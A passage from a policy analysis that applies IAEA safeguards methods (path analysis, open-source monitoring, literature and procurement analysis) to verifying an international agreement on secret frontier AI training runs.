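Analysts then turn each step into a technical objective, something inspectors should be able to detect. The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets (pieces of uranium for irradiation) in a hidden workshop, irradiate them in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium at another hidden site. The objectives are to detect the diversion, the workshop, the misuse of the reactor and the plutonium separation. Inspectors can look for the diversion and the misuse at the declared sites, but they depend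 much more on outside information to find the two hidden sites.

The agency now has software for this work. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes the program, Pathfinder, which the team responsible for a state uses to carry out the analysis in a standard way. The team gives each technical objective a performance target, setting the targets so that together they meet the agency's goals for covering the route. The program then shows the minimum frequency and intensity of the safeguards measures needed.

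### A small graph with numbers

A group that includes Clemens Listner and Irmgard Niemeyer of the German research centre in Jülich has developed a fully numerical version of path analysis. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, represents a state's options as a directed graph, in which each point is a form of material and each arrow is a process that turns one form into another. Experts score every arrow from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost, and the average is the arrow's weight. A program then finds every path that leads to weapons-usable material and adds up the weights along each one.

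An invented graph for the IAEA's example state shows the method. It adds a hidden centrifuge plant and a secret purchase of plutonium abroad as options.

| Arrow | Difficulty, time, cost | Weight | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert uranium from the declared plant | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Make targets in a hidden workshop | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Irradiate them in the declared reactor | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 50% |
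| Reprocess them at a hidden site | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 20% |
| Enrich uranium in a hidden plant | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 20% |
| Buy plutonium abroad | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 10% |

The purchase has a total weight of 3, the centrifuge route 1 + 3 = 4, and the reactor route 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. The purchase ranks as the most attractive route despite having the worst scores on the scale, because one very bad step adds less weight than several moderate ones. Adding weights favours short routes. This is partly reasonable, since every extra step takes effort, but analysts should not trust the ranking blindly. Listner and colleagues therefore keep all the plausible paths in the analysis, not only the top one.

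Next they treat the state and the inspectors as players in a game. The value of success on a route is the lowest total weight divided by that route's own weight, which gives 1 for the purchase, 0.75 for centrifuges and 0.6 for the reactor. The chance of escaping detection is the product of the chances of escaping at each step. For the reactor route it is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.18. The state's expected result is then:

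value of success × chance of escaping − penalty × chance of getting caught

With a penalty of 1, the reactor route gives 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.71, and the centrifuge route gives −0.30. Both are worse than complying, which gives roughly 0. The purchase gives 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.80, so a state that followed these numbers would buy the plutonium. To deter it, inspectors would have to raise the chance of detecting the purchase from 10% to more than 50%, and could spend less on the reactor. Listner and colleagues use a program to search for the combination of plans at which neither side can gain by changing only its own, called a Nash equilibrium, and repeat the search for different budgets.

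The result depends heavily on the chances of detection, and those for hidden plants and secret imports are the least certain numbers in the table. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that estimating them is an unsolved problem, and suggest four approaches:

- Analysts could borrow the 90% detection rate that the full set of measures achieves at declared plants, and halve it if they apply only half of the available measures. They would have almost no way to test the result.
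- They could use Bayes' theorem, which updates an initial probability as evidence arrives. They would then need an initial probability that the state is cheating, and treating states equally would mean using the same one for all of them, which hardly reflects reality.
- They could count past successes and failures. But known violations are few, and nobody can count an undetected programme until someone finds it.
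- They could estimate the error at each of five stages of information analysis, from planning to reporting, and combine the results. If each stage had a 5% chance of missing a programme, the overall chance would be 23%. Analysts would still have to estimate the error at each stage.

### The trouble with estimating time

The time needed for some steps can be calculated. Enrichment effort is usually measured in separative work units, and Iran Watch puts the output of an IR-1 centrifuge at about 0.8 units a year. Producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units, so a state would need to run about 6,000 IR-1s for a year. It is harder to estimate how long the state would take to build the centrifuges and make them work.

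Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the proposed methods and the historical evidence, and concluded that estimates of completion time can be very uncertain and biased, which could make safeguards less effective and efficient. Much of the evidence comes from Renda and colleagues, who cite researchers who applied engineering management methods to known weapons programmes. These researchers tended to get the date of the first device wrong, because motives and institutional obstacles often mattered more than engineering. Renda and colleagues also cite a study of American intelligence estimates, in which some underestimates of foreign programmes were about as large as the five-year limit for a plausible route. Analysts might therefore rule out a capability as more than five years away when the state already has it.

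Urgency can also shorten the timetable. Renda and colleagues describe a part of the wartime Manhattan Project that would have taken nearly two decades in peacetime but took less than half as long, because engineers worked faster and did several steps at once. Experts also disagree about how hard enrichment is. Some studies conclude that every method requires large and expensive facilities, while others consider a small centrifuge plant feasible for countries with little industry. Estimates are more certain for diversion and misuse, where existing plants limit what a state can do in the short run, and least certain for hidden plants, which the state can design as it likes.

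The available answers to this criticism are partial. *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (2018), which sets out the formal method, argues that a standard, reproducible procedure helps the IAEA treat states consistently and without discrimination. That addresses favouritism, but a standard procedure based on a wrong estimate will give the same wrong answer every time. Boyer and colleagues report that the revised physical model will include timelines for acquiring and operating each technology. Better starting figures should help, but they cannot show how determined a particular government is.

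*The Evolution of Information-Driven Safeguards* (Budlong-Sylvester and Pilat, 2010) had already proposed a way to use the routes that relies less on dates. Analysts would treat each route as a hypothesis, ask what inspectors should expect to see if the state were using it, and look for that evidence. They could not examine every route every year, but a systematic sample would cover many of them over several years. An error about time could still put the routes in the wrong order, but it would be less likely to exclude one altogether.

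### How many chips a secret run needs

A physical model for AI would need an account of the training run, and the basic calculation resembles the one for centrifuges:

chips needed = training compute ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 33% utilisation, a chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, performs about 2.57 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.776 million seconds). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 39,000 such chips to finish in that time. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling, so the whole cluster would use about 55 megawatts, as much as 45,000 American homes.

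Developers seldom publish the compute behind their largest models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, making it one of the largest runs with a public estimate. The biggest runs of 2026 were probably larger, so the table also includes 10²⁷. For these runs it assumes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were in wide use in 2026. Each chip runs at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and needs about 2 kilowatts, including overheads. The last row uses the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. All rows assume 33% utilisation.

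| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip | Duration | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | H100 | 90 days | 39,000 | 55 MW |
| 10²⁶ | H100 | 1 year | 9,600 | 13 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Blackwell | 90 days | 78,000 | 160 MW |
| 10²⁷ | Blackwell | 90 days | 156,000 | 310 MW |
| 10²⁴ | H100 | 90 days | 390 | 0.5 MW |

A government can make do with a smaller cluster, which is easier to hide, by running it for longer, but its rivals' models will improve in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a government that waited a year could match the first row with about 13,000 chips. An agreement would also have to define how to count operations. Nvidia rates the same chip about twice as fast for 8-bit calculations as for 16-bit ones, so without a precise definition a developer could choose whichever figure suited it.

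Like UF₆, the indicators of a training run are better evidence of AI work in general than of training itself. A fast network that joins all the chips is a better sign of training than the chips themselves, because answering customers' questions usually needs fast links only within small groups of chips. Power use that rises and falls across the whole building at once is also a better sign, because during training thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results. But neither is easy to observe without access to the site or its electricity supplier.

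### The routes to a secret frontier model

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Verifiers would have to account for the use of every known data centre, and establish that nobody has a hidden one or a large, scattered collection of chips. Path analysis also covers how the state would get the computing or the model, for which there are five main routes.

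**Domestic chip production.** A state with advanced chip factories could report fewer chips than a known factory makes. A silicon wafer holds about 60 of the largest AI chips. If half of them work, 39,000 chips take 1,300 wafers, or about 1% of a year's output from a factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month. The factory could report working chips as scrap, because outsiders do not know how many on each wafer failed. The best check may be the specialised memory that each AI chip needs, because memory makers' sales should match the number of AI chips declared. Hiding an entire factory would be much harder, since building one takes years and requires machines that very few companies make.

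A government could secretly import the chips, and smugglers have already moved AI chips past American export controls. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 39,000 would cost about $1.2 billion. The government would also need intermediaries to conceal the final buyer and a building with 55 megawatts of power. Sellers' invoices, customs entries, serial numbers and payments would record parts of the trade, and the building and its power supply may be visible from above.

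**Computing rented abroad.** A programme taking this route needs an account with a foreign cloud provider, but no chips or building at home. A run on 39,000 chips for 90 days uses 84 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour would cost about $170 million, a small fraction of the price of the chips. Nearly all the evidence is in the provider's records of customers, payments and usage, so inspectors would need help from the provider's country, which might not have joined the agreement.

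**Many small sites.** A government could spread 39,000 chips over 100 sites, each with 390 chips and a power demand of about half a megawatt. Ordinary long-distance links are far too slow for the constant exchange of results inside a normal cluster. Developers can instead let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then merge the copies, but this wastes some of the computation. If it wasted a fifth, the state would need about 49,000 chips. The purchases would be at least as large as before, more people would know about the programme, and the sites would exchange data at regular intervals. The state would need more than 3,000 sites to keep each one within the draft treaty's 16-chip limit.

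A secret programme could copy a rival's model instead of developing one from scratch. A trained model is a file, and one with a trillion internal numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Stealing it requires an insider or a way into the developer's network, and the traces, such as access logs and unusual transfers, are in the victim's systems rather than the thief's country. Unlike a theft of plutonium, copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. The programme could also put millions of questions to the rival's model and train a new one on the answers. This method, called distillation, takes far less compute but usually gives a weaker model. A state that runs a stolen model has not trained anything, so a limit on training compute would not cover the theft, and an agreement would also have to cover the possession of models.

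Analysts could turn the steps of these routes into technical objectives, as the IAEA does. Scattered sites and a hidden data centre both require tens of thousands of chips, so a good check on the chip supply would cover both routes. It would do little against renting computing power and nothing against the theft of a model. Those routes need their own objectives, such as detecting very large rentals by customers from states in the agreement and finding out quickly when a developer has lost control of a model.

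The five-year test for a plausible route would be of little use for AI. The United States and China already have large clusters and skilled engineers, so the test would rule out hardly any routes for the countries that matter most. Analysts would do better to follow Budlong-Sylvester and Pilat, decide in advance what evidence each route should leave, and check for it at intervals shorter than a training run.

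## Reading news, government records and scientific papers for signs of undeclared work

Some of the signs in the physical model appear in published sources, such as a chemist's paper on an experiment, a ministry's call for bids on a shielded laboratory, or a local newspaper's report that a metalworking plant is hiring.

### From a web page to a state's file

Since the mid-1990s, IAEA analysts have collected news, government records and scientific papers in an internal database, the Open Source Information System (OSIS). According to Skoeld, Courbon and Spence's *OSIS 2.0* (2018), staff at first searched the web by hand, printed pages as PDF files and ran scripts to load them into it. The agency began automating this work in 2016 and launched a new version in early 2018. Analysts still decide whether an item is relevant, how to categorise it and who should see it.

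Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes four steps:

1. Software searches the web for keywords about the nuclear fuel cycle. It collects news reports, government publications, company announcements, journal articles, blog and social media posts, photographs and recordings, and adds new entries twice a day.
2. The software tags each entry with the country, the facility, the publisher or author and the stage of the fuel cycle. It also predicts how relevant the entry is to safeguards and ranks it accordingly.
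3. An analyst responsible for a set of countries confirms or discards each entry and corrects wrong tags.
4. The team for each state uses the confirmed entries in its yearly evaluation.

If a regional newspaper reports that a state company is hiring forty people to machine maraging steel, keyword-matching software tags the story "enrichment" because centrifuges use that steel. An analyst who finds that the company has made aircraft landing gear in the town for twenty years discards the story. If the company is new and is next to a military research institute, the analyst keeps the story and looks for more information.

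*Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA Department* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) reports that filters processed thousands of items a day, of which analysts reviewed hundreds. The most urgent went to the safeguards department in a daily e-mail. Staff also compiled more than 100 "state files" a year, which combined technical material with background on each country's politics, economy and laws. These figures are 17 years old, and the web is much larger now. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists the agency's totals for 2025, including nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and more than 2,800 satellite images, but gives no count of documents.

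Few people do this work. The IAEA had 848 safeguards staff in 2023, including its inspectors and technicians. According to Krawec, an analyst spends five minutes to an hour a day keeping OSIS up to date. If ten analysts each spent half an hour a day at a minute per entry, they could check 300 entries a day but not 3,000, so the software's ranking largely determines which entries analysts read.

Besides their use in the yearly evaluation, confirmed entries help the teams choose locations for short-notice visits, as Kips, Stern and colleagues found in *Open Source Information Analysis to Support IAEA Complementary Access Activities* (2017). A visit is usually the only way to find out whether a suspicious document describes something real.

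### Checking papers against declared research

Barletta and colleagues note that the IAEA relies largely on open sources to check several parts of an Additional Protocol declaration, including fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, the manufacture of listed equipment and plans for new plants. Inspectors can't check the research by weighing material, so their main source is the scientific literature. Scientists need publications for their careers, and a paper has to describe its methods well enough for other specialists to judge them.

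The IAEA has run a nuclear literature database since 1970. Over the past two decades, it has gained an average of more than 100,000 records a year from member states and publishers such as Elsevier (Bales, 2025). Analysts also use subscription databases, because common search engines cover only a small fraction of what exists.

Imagine that a state declares one research reactor and no work on reprocessing. An analyst finds a paper by three of its chemists on recovering uranium from irradiated targets with tributyl phosphate, the solvent used in the standard process for separating plutonium. The analyst would go through it roughly like this:

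- The authors' addresses show which institute did the work, and the analyst checks whether the state has declared that building.
- The methods section gives the materials and quantities. If the chemists dissolved 2 grams of irradiated uranium, the state's accounts should contain it.
- The equipment matters too. Work on irradiated uranium needs shielding, so the laboratory probably has a hot cell, a heavily shielded room with remote handling, which may also be missing from the declaration.
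- The acknowledgements often name whoever paid and whichever reactor irradiated the targets.
- The authors' other papers show whether this was a single experiment or part of a programme, and their co-authors may lead to another institute.

Co-authorship is useful evidence because a project needs several kinds of specialist. Two laser physicists publishing together reveals little, but if one of them begins to publish with a uranium metallurgist and an expert on metal vapours, their combined skills are the ones a laser enrichment project would need, since it uses lasers to separate uranium-235 atoms from a vapour. All three may be working on something harmless, but an analyst would want to see how the state had declared the work.

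Publishing such a paper breaks no rule, but the state may have had a duty to declare the work, unless it was basic science, which is exempt. Searches also miss relevant papers. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, points out that a search query finds only papers containing its exact terms. A query for "tributyl phosphate" will miss a paper that uses only "TBP".

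Sometimes the sign of undeclared work is that papers on a subject stop appearing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried work on nuclear fission, which had been an extremely active subject two years earlier. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. He was right about the secrecy, but he could not have learned from the journals where the work was, how large it was or how far it had got.

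### Egypt and South Korea

Literature analysis had its clearest success in Egypt, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. In February 2005, ElBaradei reported to the Board that the agency had identified open documents by current and former staff of the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority. The documents suggested that Egypt had done unreported work on extracting and converting uranium and on irradiating and reprocessing uranium targets.

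The papers gave the IAEA grounds to ask specific questions, and it learned the rest from Egypt's answers and inspectors' visits. Egypt acknowledged about a dozen irradiation experiments between 1990 and 2003, which used little more than a gram of uranium in all. It said they were meant to make medical isotopes and that nobody had separated plutonium. Egypt also held unreported material, including 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride (an intermediate in making uranium metal) and about 3 kg of uranium metal. No paper could have provided a reliable inventory of this material. ElBaradei called the repeated failures to report a matter of concern, but found that what inspectors had seen so far was consistent with Egypt's account.

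Egypt attributed the failures to a different reading of its obligations. Scientists in a deliberately hidden programme would be unlikely to have published the experiments under their own names. Literature analysis therefore works better against states that are careless or have misunderstood their duties than against states that are hiding something. It can also be slow. Some of the Egyptian work was over a decade old when the agency raised it.

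Publications played a smaller part in South Korea. Staff at a state research institute had published on using lasers to separate isotopes of elements other than uranium, and inspectors had asked to see the laser laboratories, but the government had refused. The papers showed that the institute had the skills to enrich uranium, but not that it had done so. South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, which meant that the government had to declare such research and expected inspectors to have access. That August it told the IAEA that scientists at the institute had used lasers in 2000 to make about a fifth of a gram of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10% and a maximum of 77%.

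South Korea had also separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982, and the evidence was again physical. Samples that inspectors took in the late 1990s at a disused reactor site in Seoul contained traces of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The government acknowledged the experiment years later. In November 2004, the Board shared ElBaradei's serious concern about South Korea's failures to report but did not refer the case to the Security Council.

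### What machine learning adds

The software that ranks entries by relevance is the most developed use of machine learning in this part of safeguards. Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024), who are agency staff, write in *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* that such methods have improved the collection and review of information. Parada and colleagues describe two prototypes for OSIS, one that predicts how relevant a new document is and one that assigns documents to parts of the physical model. They add that the agency wanted better ways to measure how similar documents are, so that analysts could spot new research topics and match common research across collaborating states. Such methods could also find papers that refer to tributyl phosphate only as "TBP".

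In the year to June 2025, the IAEA extended its automatic collection and continuous monitoring alerts. It also gave the safeguards department a chatbot that runs on the agency's own computers without an internet connection, to keep confidential information in-house. So far, the chatbot is mainly for administrative support.

In January 2025 the department invited 30 outside experts to a workshop. The IAEA's report on it, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, concludes that AI already helps analysts find and prioritise open-source items, but that it cannot replace them or recommend safeguards conclusions. The experts suggested small, transparent models for narrow tasks such as sorting text, partly because staff can see how they work. They also warned that language models invent plausible answers, and that a search system may give a wrong answer when it should report finding nothing.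 This warning matters especially for completeness, because analysts often need to know whether an institute has published nothing on a subject.

Neither the workshop report nor the Oak Ridge report gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the ranking misses. In an invented example, 5,000 items arrive each day and 20 of them are important. If the software flags 90% of the important items and wrongly flags 4% of the others, analysts receive 217 items (18 + 199) and miss 2 important ones a day, or about 730 a year. A looser setting might catch 99% of the important items but wrongly flag 15% of the others, and analysts would have to read about 770 items a day.

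The misses would also follow a pattern, because software trained on what analysts confirmed in the past will rank highly whatever resembles known programmes. Analysts might never see evidence of a state using an unfamiliar method. A partial remedy is to have people read a random sample of what the software rejects. In the example, reading 100 rejected items a day would turn up about 15 important ones a year, enough for a rough estimate of the total missed.

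Language models have improved a great deal since January 2025, and some of the workshop's technical cautions may be out of date. But its insistence on human judgement rests on accountability as well as accuracy. If the agency accuses a government of hiding nuclear material, a member of staff has to be able to explain the finding to that government.

### Closed countries, unread languages and forged documents

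North Korea publishes very little that is useful to analysts. According to Georgia Tech's account of nuclear inspections, outsiders have relied on satellite images, airborne radioactive particles and seismic data since the country expelled inspectors in 2009. *Improving Data Access and Credibility in Low-Information Environments*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, proposes adding the state's own propaganda and photographs, along with reports from third parties. In September 2024, for example, state media published pictures of Kim Jong Un walking through a hall full of centrifuges. Although the government had chosen what to show, specialists could still study the machines and their arrangement.

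Such fragments of information can support estimates. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Expands Research Reach and Uptake at INMM 67th Annual Meeting* (2026) reports that technical organisations now use the estimates of North Korea's stock of highly enriched uranium that the network made with VERTIC, a verification research group. Such estimates are useful for a known programme, but finding an unknown one in such a closed country from its publications would be much harder.

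Even in open countries, a tender or regional newspaper may exist only in a language that few analysts read. By 2009, the IAEA had hired staff with language skills, gained access to multilingual collections and used regional collection centres that member states had helped to set up. Barletta and colleagues said the agency lacked the people to translate more articles and was evaluating machine translation. Good translation software removes much of this obstacle, but only for documents that somebody has collected.

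Documents can also be false. In early 2003, the IAEA received letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Analysts checked them against public information and found several errors, including the signature of a minister who had left office about a decade before the letter was dated. In March, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic. Parada and colleagues quote his later remark that such checks can come down to "google searches and common sense".

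The forger of the Niger letters made careless mistakes that current AI tools would avoid. The 2025 workshop report predicts disinformation on an unprecedented scale, and *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that it could affect scientific literature as well as news. Parada and colleagues worry that a state could forge satellite images to incriminate a rival or conceal its own work. A government might also generate a few hundred unremarkable papers that credit a secret institute with cancer research. Analysts would have to look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as foreign co-authors who remember the work, citations from unrelated groups or deliveries of the equipment the papers mention.

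The IAEA's main defence is corroboration, which works only if the sources are independent. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that a plant exists at 1 to 100. A news report that is ten times as likely to appear if the plant exists as if it doesn't would raise the odds to 1 to 10. A second report of equal weight from an independent source would make them even. But if the second newspaper copied the first, the odds stay at 1 to 10, however many others print the story. OSIS records each item's publisher, but someone still has to find out where the publisher got the story.

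### What a collection for AI would gather

Krawec proposes an "OSIS for AI", a public database of model releases, research papers, company disclosures, conference proceedings, social media posts, patents and shipping information on computing hardware. Its tags would cover country, company, model and hardware. No government or developer would have to consent, so an independent research group could begin at once.

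Its keywords would need as much care as the nuclear ones. "Artificial intelligence" matches millions of documents, nearly all of them useless for this purpose. The useful content is whatever reveals the size of a training run or the preparation for one:

| Source | Content that would count | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific paper | Failure rates or recovery methods for one job on more than 10,000 accelerators | Somebody has run a job of that size | A short test, or a run on a foreign partner's cluster |
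| Scientific paper | Test results for an unnamed model larger than any the laboratory has released | An unpublished model exists | The model belongs to someone else |
| Patent | A method for keeping thousands of chips in step during training | The applicant is working on large runs | Firms patent ideas that they never use |
| Job notice | Experience of very large training runs, with the work at a named town | A team is forming near a site | The firm is exaggerating, or wants to hire ahead of need |
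| Public tender | Network equipment and liquid cooling for thousands of accelerators | The size, place and date of a future cluster | Weather forecasting, or answering customers' questions |

None of these signs would be close to proof on its own. Reed and Feldman's separate scores for physical-model indicators help in weighing them. A paper on failures during training is highly specific, but a laboratory can easily decide not to write one. Network equipment and cooling are much less specific, but every large cluster needs them, and public bodies in many countries have to advertise big purchases. Most patent offices publish an application about 18 months after filing, by which time the model may be obsolete.

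Parts of such a collection already exist. Epoch AI keeps public databases of notable models, with estimates of their training compute, and of large AI clusters and data centres. It estimated in 2025 that its cluster data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, records authors, institutions and citations, which is enough to trace co-authorship. The TOP500 list, updated twice a year, ranks only supercomputers whose owners submit results. These sources cover published models and well-known sites best.

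Scientific papers can reveal powerful computers that their owners don't publicize. The owners of a new Sunway supercomputer in China kept it off the TOP500 list, but Chinese scientists described it while competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in high-performance computing, which they won in 2021. Like the chemists in Egypt, they wanted credit for their work. *BaGuaLu*, a 2022 paper by Ma and colleagues, reported using more than 37 million of the machine's processor cores to train AI models at over 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about four months. The paper described a demonstration, not a finished frontier model, but it made the machine's existence and approximate capability public.

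A public collection would let other researchers check its findings and correct its mistakes, but it would also show a government exactly which documents had revealed its undeclared work. An international agency could publish the ordinary data and keep its keywords and unresolved questions confidential, as the IAEA does with much of its work.

### A laboratory that keeps its largest model unpublished

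Suppose a state has agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the hypothetical agreement described earlier. Its national AI laboratory publishes 150 papers a year and has released three models, the largest trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It has declared no run above the threshold, but it has secretly trained a much larger model.

An analyst finds a tender for network equipment to connect about 33,000 accelerators, and then a paper by the laboratory's engineers on recovering from hardware faults. The paper mentions a single job that occupied 32,768 chips for 40 days. If they were Blackwell chips working at 33% of their rated speed, as in the earlier table, the calculation is:

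32,768 chips × 8.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 3.46 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run would have been nine times the threshold. Even at 10% utilisation it would still have exceeded the threshold, at almost 3 × 10²⁵. The laboratory might answer that the job used dummy data to test the equipment, or that it was a long physics simulation. An agency with the right to ask could request the job's logs and interview the engineers. The IAEA was in this position with Egypt.

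A more careful laboratory would delete the numbers and write only "a large cluster". The analyst would then have the tender, which shows capacity but not use, and perhaps a gap in publications like the one Flerov noticed. Suppose 40 of the laboratory's researchers normally publish every year, and each has a 10% chance of publishing nothing in any given year. It would be normal for four of them to publish nothing. The chance of 12 or more doing so would be about 1 in 2,600 if their reasons were unrelated, but a start-up might have hired the whole team. Many AI companies also publish little about their best models, so a gap in publications is weaker evidence in AI than it was in fission physics. The analyst could check where the missing researchers now work and whether they still share an address.

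If the laboratory bought its equipment through secret military contracts and hired people who had never published, analysts would probably find nothing in these sources. They would then have to depend on chip sales, electricity use, satellite images or someone willing to talk.

Tenders also give earlier warning than papers. The laboratory has to order network equipment months before a training run and recruit engineers before it starts, whereas a paper may come out half a year after the run ends. To detect a 40-day run in time, analysts would have to put most of their effort into tracking purchases and hiring.

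## How the IAEA uses customs records and refused orders

A government can stop its scientists from publishing, but a secret nuclear programme still has to buy equipment and materials. A centrifuge plant needs special steel or carbon fibre, vacuum pumps, corrosion-resistant valves and precise pressure gauges, and few countries make all of these. In *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, a speech to an IAEA forum, Fitzpatrick (2007) said that at least a dozen countries had tried to buy nuclear technology secretly, and that every country with nuclear weapons had depended on important technology from abroad.

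Purchases leave records with sellers and, when goods cross a border, with customs. The export reports that states file under the Additional Protocol cover only part of this trade, because a government can report only the exports it knows about. The IAEA therefore also uses companies' records of orders they refused and the statistics that customs services compile for tax and economic purposes.

### Libya's supplier

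In December 2003 Libya announced that it had been secretly pursuing nuclear weapons and would give up the programme. Tarvainen (2009), who headed the IAEA's trade analysis unit, writes in *Unfair Trade* that the agency had noticed weak signs of the programme earlier but could not tell whether they mattered.

Libya had bought its centrifuge technology from a network led by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment. Khan had built up his contacts while buying for Pakistan with the state's money and authority, but the sales to Libya were almost entirely private business. The network agreed to make the centrifuge parts, assemble them elsewhere, and install and run the machines at a site outside Tripoli. Fitzpatrick counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that dealt with Khan. They were loosely connected, and some arranged deals without him.

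This was awkward for a system that examines one state at a time. Suppose workshops in three countries make parts, a trader in a fourth collects them, and a fifth country receives them. The IAEA's file on each of the first four might contain at most one odd shipment, and their governments might know nothing about it. Tarvainen writes that the agency had no verification tools designed for such networks.

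In November 2004 the IAEA set up the Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit to bring together everything it knew about secret procurement. The unit investigated known networks, looked for unknown ones and kept a record for later analysts. In 2006 the IAEA added a procurement outreach programme, through which it asked governments and companies for information that no safeguards agreement obliged them to give. It had contacted about 20 states by the end of 2007.

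### What a refused order reveals

A trading firm in a free port might e-mail a maker of vacuum valves, asking for 300 valves for a corrosive gas, with nickel-plated bodies of a particular size, but refusing to say who will use them. If the sales manager declines the order, nothing is exported, so customs has no record of it. There may be no licence application either, in which case the only record is in the company's inbox.

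That e-mail can be more useful than the record of a completed sale. A smuggler can describe valves to customs as plumbing supplies, but has to tell the manufacturer exactly what to make, or the parts won't fit. The dimensions, alloy and tolerances may point to a particular centrifuge design. Marinova's *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* (2014) reports that several states gave the IAEA complete original details of enquiries received by specialist suppliers. A summary that mentioned only "industrial valves" would leave out most of the evidence.

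The refusal also gives earlier warning, because the agency may learn of the need before the plant has the equipment. The buyer will probably try another supplier. Fitzpatrick says Pakistan, Iraq and Iran often used two or three agents or front companies to seek the same product. Iraq also split its purchases into orders too small to trigger export controls, and assumed, usually correctly, that a government that stopped one order would not look for the others. If companies in three countries each refuse an enquiry for 100 valves of the same unusual size, each government sees one dubious order for 100, but an agency that receives all three reports can see that somebody wants 300.

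An enquiry shows only that someone wants to buy an item. Honest buyers also ask several suppliers for quotes, and a middleman may be buying for a customer whom the supplier cannot identify. Some of Iran's front companies sought parts for missiles and conventional weapons as well as for centrifuges. The agency needs other information to connect a refused order to a state, and then to a nuclear activity there.

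Companies have some incentive to help the IAEA, because an illegal export can bring heavy fines and the loss of export privileges. Governments can be more reluctant. Fitzpatrick explains that some did not want the IAEA to deal directly with their firms because the agency would not share damaging information about a buyer in return. It cited confidentiality, even when the information would have helped officials decide on an export licence. The agency could not simply relax this confidentiality, because it encourages other states to contribute information.

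### Pressure gauges in the customs statistics

Customs records become useful when an order succeeds and the goods cross a border. Versino, Cojazzi and Contini of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed these sources for the IAEA. Their *Understanding nuclear trade* distinguishes between two forms in which governments release the records.

Transactional data consist of individual customs declarations. An entry may give the type of goods, a short description, the quantity, value, date and port, and the names of the buyer and seller. Only some countries release these details, and private companies usually sell access to them. Statistical data add the entries together. A typical record gives the amount of one class of goods that one country exported to another in a month or a year, without naming the companies. The United Nations' Comtrade database, the widest source of this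 kind, had 150 reporting countries at the time of the survey. Other countries' export figures can show what a country buys even if it publishes nothing itself.

Both kinds of data use the Harmonized System (HS), a classification that customs services apply worldwide. It divides traded goods into about 5,000 groups, each with a six-digit code. The first two digits give a broad chapter, the next two a heading and the last two a subheading. For example, chapter 90 covers optical, measuring and medical instruments, heading 9026 covers instruments that measure liquids and gases, and subheading 9026.20 covers those that measure pressure.

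Customs officials designed HS codes for tariffs and statistics, so the codes do not match the lists of nuclear equipment. A controlled item may fall under several codes, and a single code may cover several controlled items along with thousands of ordinary products. An analyst therefore needs a table that links each item to its likely codes. The European Union publishes one for its export control list. For example, the table links pressure transducers, which turn pressure into an electrical signal, to HS 9026.20.

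Exporting countries control certain transducers because they can measure the pressure of uranium hexafluoride in a centrifuge plant. Chemical plants and chip factories use them too. The customs code that covers them, HS 9026.20, also covers gauges for boilers and workshops, so searching by code alone returns many irrelevant records. Versino and colleagues use price to pick out the controlled transducers, which cost around $1,000 each, much more than ordinary gauges and much less than the most sophisticated instruments. The analyst divides the value of each shipment by the number of items and keeps only records with a unit value between $800 and $1,200.

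They applied this filter to two years of monthly exports to an unnamed country. The unfiltered records varied enormously in quantity and value. The filter reduced them to a short list that could justify asking what the goods were. The invented records below show how the filter works and where it goes wrong.

| Monthly record | Items | Total value | Unit value | Passes the filter? | What was in it |
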